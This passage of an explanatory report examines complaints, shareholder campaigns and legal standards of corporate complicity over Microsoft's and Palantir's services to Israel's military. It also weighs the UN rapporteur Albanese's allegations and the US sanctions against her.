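European privacy law allows a data-protection regulator to demand access to personal data during an investigation, so a regulator could examine data that Covington did not. In December 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for Microsoft, confirmed that it had received a complaint alleging that the company illegally stored data on Palestinians for Israeli military surveillance. The commission said the complaint was "currently under assessment". AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) names the advocacy group Ekō as the complainant, while the investors' statement names the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

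Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch human rights group, filed another complaint with the Dutch Data Protection Authority on 7 December 2026. It concerns Al-Munaseq, an app that Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to travel for work, medical care or family visits. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), Politico reported that internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower link the app to data held in Middenmeer. The Guardian had already connected this Dutch site with the call archive.

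The complainants say permit holders must send a selfie with their phone's location switched on to prove they have returned to the West Bank. They allege that the app collects more data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud, according to *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop.

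Amnesty's check supports the claim about where the data is processed, but it doesn't establish what Israeli agencies do with the data. The groups cite a technical review warning that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they call this a high-risk capability, not proven use, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026).

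A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company takes the allegations seriously and will investigate them and answer regulators' questions directly. The spokesperson added that, for privacy reasons, Microsoft does not monitor what customers run on its cloud, but that all customers must follow its terms. The same position left Microsoft unable to confirm what was in the call archive.

Microsoft may have a legal defence, because European privacy law puts most duties on whoever decides why to collect the data, presumably the Israeli authorities, and fewer on a company that processes it for them. The Dutch regulator can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for some violations. It could also order Microsoft to stop the processing, which would matter more to permit holders than a fine, although Israel might then move the app elsewhere.

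### Warning letters and shareholder votes

On 7 December 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft and its executives a second warning letter, a year after the first. The signatories included the Abolitionist Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the European Legal Support Center. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups allege a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that the company's contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. No court has made such a finding against Microsoft. The groups want the full results of the Unit 8200 inquiry, an independent investigation of all contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to violations, and an end to any services that do. Such a letter can make it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know about the risk.

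The groups timed the letter for the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December. Shareholders were due to vote there, for the second time, on whether to ask for a report on how well the company's human rights checks prevent customers from using AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war.

A proposal for such a report failed at the December 2025 meeting, with 26.34% of the votes cast in favour, according to Microsoft. The board had opposed it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the two big firms that advise investors on how to vote had disagreed, with Institutional Shareholder Services supporting the proposal and Glass Lewis opposing it.

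JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal. In a joint press release after the vote, ADL (2025) said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and demanded conflict-specific checks "targeting Israel". The issue of Israel certainly mobilised many of the proposal's supporters. But a separate proposal at the same meeting, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, won 27.48% of the vote. The totals don't show whether the same investors backed both, but the similar results suggest that much of the support came from a general wish for human rights reporting.

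For 2026, the sponsors cited alleged misuse by US immigration authorities and in China, as well as by Israel. They reported that the filers held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before but still a tiny part of the company. If shareholders get their report, its usefulness will depend on whether Microsoft lets the assessors examine more than its own business records.

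## When does supplying a military make a company complicit?

The answer depends on the standard. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company may have to act simply because a customer uses its product to do harm. A criminal court would have to find that a particular person knowingly gave substantial help to a crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) would usually have to find that the person meant to help the crime happen. People on both sides of this dispute use "complicit" in all three senses, which is one reason they misunderstand each other.

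### The UN Guiding Principles

The 2011 Guiding Principles are not binding, but many large companies, including Microsoft, have promised to follow them. The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm.

- A company **causes** harm when its own conduct does the damage, as when a factory poisons its workers. It must stop and make amends.
- A company **contributes** when it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It must end its own part, use its influence to reduce the harm that remains, and share in making amends.
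- A company is **directly linked** when a customer does harm through its product but the company did not help bring the harm about. It must use what influence it has and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. It does not have to compensate the victims.

For a cloud company, the hard question is usually whether it contributed to a harm or was only linked to it, and the answer can change over time. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised, in guidance about banks, that a company that knows of a continuing harm and takes no reasonable steps against it may eventually count as contributing to it.

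### Aiding and abetting

Customary international law is the unwritten law that courts derive from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Under it, someone who helps another commit a crime is complicit only if the help has a substantial effect on the crime and the helper knows that it assists the crime. The helper doesn't have to want the crime to happen. For genocide, the helper must know that the killers intend to destroy a group, but need not share that intention.

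Two trials after the Second World War show how much a supplier's guilt can depend on knowledge. Both concerned Zyklon B, a pesticide that the SS used in its gas chambers. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the gas, and his deputy because they knew what the SS was doing with it, even though the product also had legitimate uses. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted directors of IG Farben, which part-owned the gas's distributor, on charges over the gas because prosecutors had not proved that they knew how the SS was using it.

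Supplying an army is a harder case than supplying a gas chamber, because much of what an army does is lawful. In 2013 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not "specifically directed" his help at their crimes. The Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected that requirement later that year, as did another panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2014. The usual test is therefore again whether the supplier knew the help would assist crimes and whether it had a substantial effect on them, but the acquittal shows that judges can be reluctant to convict someone for supplying a force at war.

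Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the ICC, requires that a person help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A seller who knows about the crime but doesn't care could therefore be guilty under customary law but not under this provision. Article 25(3)(d) could cover some of these sellers, because it applies to people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. The ICC tries only individuals, so it could try an executive but not Microsoft.

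### What American courts allow

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the US Supreme Court closed the main route for foreign victims to sue American companies over such help. The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes. They alleged that Cisco built a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture them. They sued mainly under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law.

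On 23 June 2026, six justices ruled that courts may not create new rights to sue under that statute, so nobody can sue under it for aiding and abetting such violations either. The court also ruled that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets victims sue torturers, does not cover people who only aid and abet torture. Two of the three dissenters agreed with that result. The majority left in place a few eighteenth-century claims, such as piracy and offences against ambassadors, and Congress can still create new ones.

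The court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, and their allegations went well beyond anything publicly known about the cloud companies' role in Gaza. The plaintiffs said Cisco designed the system for the persecution, advertised its usefulness for that purpose in China and kept upgrading it from California. If that claim cannot reach trial, a Palestinian's claim over rented storage would fail under the same two laws. The ruling also reduces the pressure on companies to settle. The majority noted that many earlier plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, though few won a final judgment.

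American prosecutors could in theory charge a company with aiding war crimes or genocide, but an administration seems very unlikely to do so over help to an ally. A case is more likely in another country's courts.

### What Albanese alleges

Albanese (2025) makes the fullest claim of complicity in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, which she presented to the UN Human Rights Council as Special Rapporteur. She asked the public for evidence, received more than 200 submissions and built a database of about 1,000 corporate entities. She sent her allegations to more than 45 of the entities she names, and 18 replied. The Council's advance version of June 2025 gives 15 replies, so some early coverage uses the lower figure.

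Press counts of the companies she names also differ. Al Jazeera counted 48 and Reuters more than 60. This is probably partly because her definition of a "corporate entity" includes universities, charities and state bodies. Anyone counting also has to decide whether to count a parent and its subsidiaries as one company or several. The 1,000 entities in her database are not a published list of the accused.

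Her legal argument starts from the Guiding Principles and their three levels of involvement. She adds that companies in conflict zones must check more thoroughly for harm, and that these checks do not by themselves protect them from liability. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful. She argues that this leaves "no room for doubt" that business with any component of the occupation is connected to serious violations, and that companies therefore have a prima facie duty to withdraw "totally and unconditionally". Those that stay, she writes, "may be found to have knowingly contributed" to crimes including apartheid and genocide. An annex sets out the legal framework.

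Her technology allegations vary a good deal in strength. She writes that IBM's Israeli subsidiary has run the population authority's central database since 2019, which allows the state to collect and use biometric data on Palestinians and supports its permit system. She cites an Israeli government notice about the contract, among other sources. The claim is fairly specific, but it concerns control of movement rather than the bombing of Gaza.

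Albanese alleges that Microsoft's products are embedded in Israel's police, prisons and schools, including schools in settlements, and that the company has been integrating its systems across the military since 2003. Her sources include a government tender and an Israeli news story, but also the boycott movement's website and a post by the campaign No Tech for Apartheid.

She also alleges that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon give Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology, and that they stepped in when the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023. For these claims she relies heavily on reporting by +972 Magazine, The Guardian, The Washington Post and DCD, and on confidential submissions that readers cannot check. Her report and that journalism are therefore not independent evidence.

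Most of the military's data on Azure was later reported to be in the Netherlands, within reach of European regulators. That weakens Albanese's claim in this passage that the companies' servers in Israel shield the data from accountability. Her report came too early to cover the call archive, which is the best evidence against any of these companies.

Albanese claims only that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" Palantir supplied predictive policing technology, core infrastructure for military software and its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Investigators use that standard, which is well below the proof required in a criminal trial. Several of her sources are Palantir's own blog, product page and financial filing, which can show what the company sells but not what Israel received. She discusses Palantir in the same paragraph as Lavender and Gospel but does not claim that it built them,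 and Palantir denies that it did.

She also quotes Karp's reply in April 2025 to the accusation that Palantir had killed Palestinians: "mostly terrorists, that's true". She treats this and the company's board meeting in Tel Aviv as a sign that its executives had knowledge and purpose. The remark suggests that Karp accepted some connection between Palantir's work and the killing, but it is poor evidence of a criminal purpose. Killing enemy fighters in war is generally lawful, and Karp was claiming that most of the dead were terrorists.

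### Objections to her argument

Albanese treats genocide as an established fact, but no international court has yet ruled on whether it has occurred. South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. In January 2024 the court found it plausible that "at least some of the rights" of Palestinians under the Genocide Convention were at risk, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Long wait for decision in SA’s genocide case at ICJ*. The court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocide but did not find that genocide had happened.

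Israel filed its written defence in March 2026. It argues that it fought Hamas, not civilians, and calls the genocide accusation a "blood libel" (JNS, *Israel rejects South Africa’s ‘blood libel’ genocide case*). The South African Presidency says Israel also disputes the court's jurisdiction. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's final written answer in May 2029, so a judgment is unlikely before late 2029. In August 2026 South Africa gave the court a dossier alleging that Israel had ignored the court's interim orders, according to a statement from South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO, *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance*, 2026).

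South Africa will have to meet a demanding test. In earlier genocide cases the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence, and inferred an intent to destroy a group only if no other inference was reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that this makes findings of genocide rare by design. The test was at issue again in The Gambia's case against Myanmar. The court scheduled its judgment in that case for 19 November 2026, according to *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators on Myanmar (IIMM).

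In September 2025 an independent UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the finding as distorted and false. The commission is not a court, but its finding makes it harder for a supplier to say it had no warning.

Helping with a war crime is enough for a case against a supplier, even without genocide. The ICC has issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant, but they centre on the starvation of civilians, in which cloud computing has no obvious part. A prosecutor would need a crime that the technology helped with, such as an unlawful airstrike.

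Companies can also argue that general-purpose services are too remote from any crime. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), ruling unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms, largely because they had treated it like any other user. Microsoft cannot say quite the same about Israel's military, because it gave the military top priority and its engineers worked directly with intelligence units. The remoteness argument is good for a standard product that nobody adapted, but it weakens as the company provides more support.

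Israel and its supporters stress its right to defend itself after 7 October. The South African government answers, in The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines SA Israel genocide Gaza case*, that self-defence "is no defence to genocide". That is correct, and it applies to war crimes too, since a country with a right to fight can still fight unlawfully. But the right to self-defence counts against the idea that all help to Israel's military is wrong. Protecting its networks from cyberattack, for example, is very different from helping it choose targets.

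Albanese comes close to that idea, and this is the weakest part of her argument. She sets out three levels of involvement but then tells every company connected to the occupation to leave, so it hardly matters whether a company sold spreadsheet software or a targeting system. The ICJ's advisory opinion doesn't settle which companies are complicit, because it addressed the duties of Israel, other states and the UN, not those of companies. The ICJ case closest to this dispute, Nicaragua's case over German arms exports to Israel, is also against a state, and the court was still hearing Germany's preliminary objections in September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

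In Albanese's defence, the Guiding Principles do tell a linked company to consider leaving if it can't change its customer's behaviour, and she writes only that companies "may" be found to have contributed. But a conditional duty to consider leaving is much weaker than a duty to withdraw totally and unconditionally.

Critics also accuse her of bias. UN Watch, a group that campaigns against her, repeats the charge that she spreads antisemitism and "Holocaust inversion", the portrayal of Israelis as the new Nazis. Her report does read like a prosecutor's brief, and it relies on groups that want a boycott. These are good reasons to check each claim against its footnote, but they do not make the claims false. For example, the Israeli government notice about IBM's contract is equally good evidence whoever cites it.

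### The US sanctions on Albanese

On 9 July 2025, a week after the date on her report, Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed sanctions on her. According to a concurring opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Cali v. Trump* (2026), his stated reason was that she had "directly engaged with" the ICC in efforts to prosecute Americans and Israelis without their countries' consent. Rubio cited her support for the warrants against Netanyahu and Gallant and her call to prosecute Americans for providing goods to Israel. In his announcement, he also complained about letters she had sent to American companies, including technology firms.

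The sanctions block her American assets and bar Americans from dealing with her, according to JURIST's *US appeals court maintains sanctions on UN Palestine rights expert* (2026). Her husband and daughter sued after the UN refused to let her sue. On 13 May 2026, District Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the sanctions. He held that she had enough ties to the United States, including a home in Washington and an American daughter, for the First Amendment to protect her speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overrides US sanctions on UN official*. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks sanctions against UN expert on Palestine* (2026) quotes him describing her recommendations to the ICC as "nothing more than her opinion".

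On 15 June, however, the appeals court let the government enforce the sanctions while the appeal continues, except for dealings allowed under two Treasury licences covering the family's home and the daughter's care. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. He relied mainly on a brief about Israeli officials that Albanese had filed with the ICC in 2024, not on her report about companies.

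The sanctions were still in force in late October 2026, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called them unacceptable, according to Federalna's *Sankcije Francesci Albanese i Međunarodnom krivičnom sudu su neprihvatljive* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN urges Costa Rica to let in Palestinians rapporteur* (2026) reports that in November Costa Rica refused to let Albanese in, citing an "international alert over links to terrorist acts", and that the UN urged it to reconsider. The court case concerns whether the US government may punish her for what she says, and won't settle whether she is right about Microsoft or Palantir.

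### Three contracts under the same tests

Suppose Microsoft's $125.4 million licence covers Word and Outlook for office staff at the defence ministry. An officer may well write up a target in Word, so under the Guiding Principles Microsoft is arguably linked to any resulting harm and should use what influence it has. Supplying the licence is hard to call a contribution to that harm, and harder still to call a crime, because a word processor has no substantial effect on an airstrike. The answer would change if the licence covered software that runs military operations, or if Microsoft had adapted the software for a combat unit.

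There is a good case that Microsoft contributed to a violation of privacy on a huge scale by hosting the unit's archive of recorded calls on Azure. Microsoft says it did not know what the unit stored, but its engineers reportedly knew to expect audio files, and under the Guiding Principles a company should investigate a risk like that. If Microsoft did contribute, switching off the storage met only part of its duty, because it would also owe some form of remedy to the people whose calls the unit recorded.

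The criminal case is much weaker. Mass surveillance is not by itself a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the archive substantially helped an unlawful strike. The Unit 8200 sources who say it helped to prepare strikes have not publicly identified one that a court could examine. The prosecutor would also have to prove that a particular person at Microsoft knew about such crimes and kept helping. Combining an engineer's knowledge in Israel with an executive's signature in Redmond would not be enough. A strike file that cites a stored call, together with an email showing that a manager knew how the unit used such calls, could satisfy the customary test. That evidence would probably still fail the ICC's purpose test, unless the email showed that the manager wanted to help with the crime.

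Palantir's agreement was for "war-related missions", so the company cannot claim that it didn't know its customer was fighting a war. That doesn't mean it knew of any crime, and its responsibility also depends on what it supplied. If it only helped with logistics and manpower, it may be no more than linked to any unlawful strike. If its software proposed targets that the military then bombed unlawfully, Palantir contributed, and its help could easily count as substantial. Criminal guilt would then depend on what its executives knew about those strikes and whether they carried on after they found out. The contract and the list of units using the software would show what Palantir supplied, and its internal messages might show what the executives knew and when.
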